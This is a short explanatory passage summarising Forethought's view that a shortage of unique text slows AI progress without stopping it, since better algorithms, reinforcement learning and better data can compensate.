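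Based on the evidence from 2026, a shortage of good text has probably lowered the return on pre-training, but other methods seem to have more than made up for it. It is less certain whether they can keep doing so. Forethought notes that skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer poorly to other kinds of work, so developers may have to build training tasks for each kind.

Forethought expects a shortage of unique text to slow progress without stopping it, because better algorithms reach the same capabilities with less compute and less data. It also expects AI systems to take over the search for such algorithms, which can reuse the same text in every experiment. This argument is weaker if much of the measured gain in efficiency came from better data rather than better algorithms. Forethought concedes that it may have, and the 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gains support this, at least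 for small models. Once data is as good as the best human work, improving it further means creating something better than any existing example, which Forethought thinks is possible but harder.
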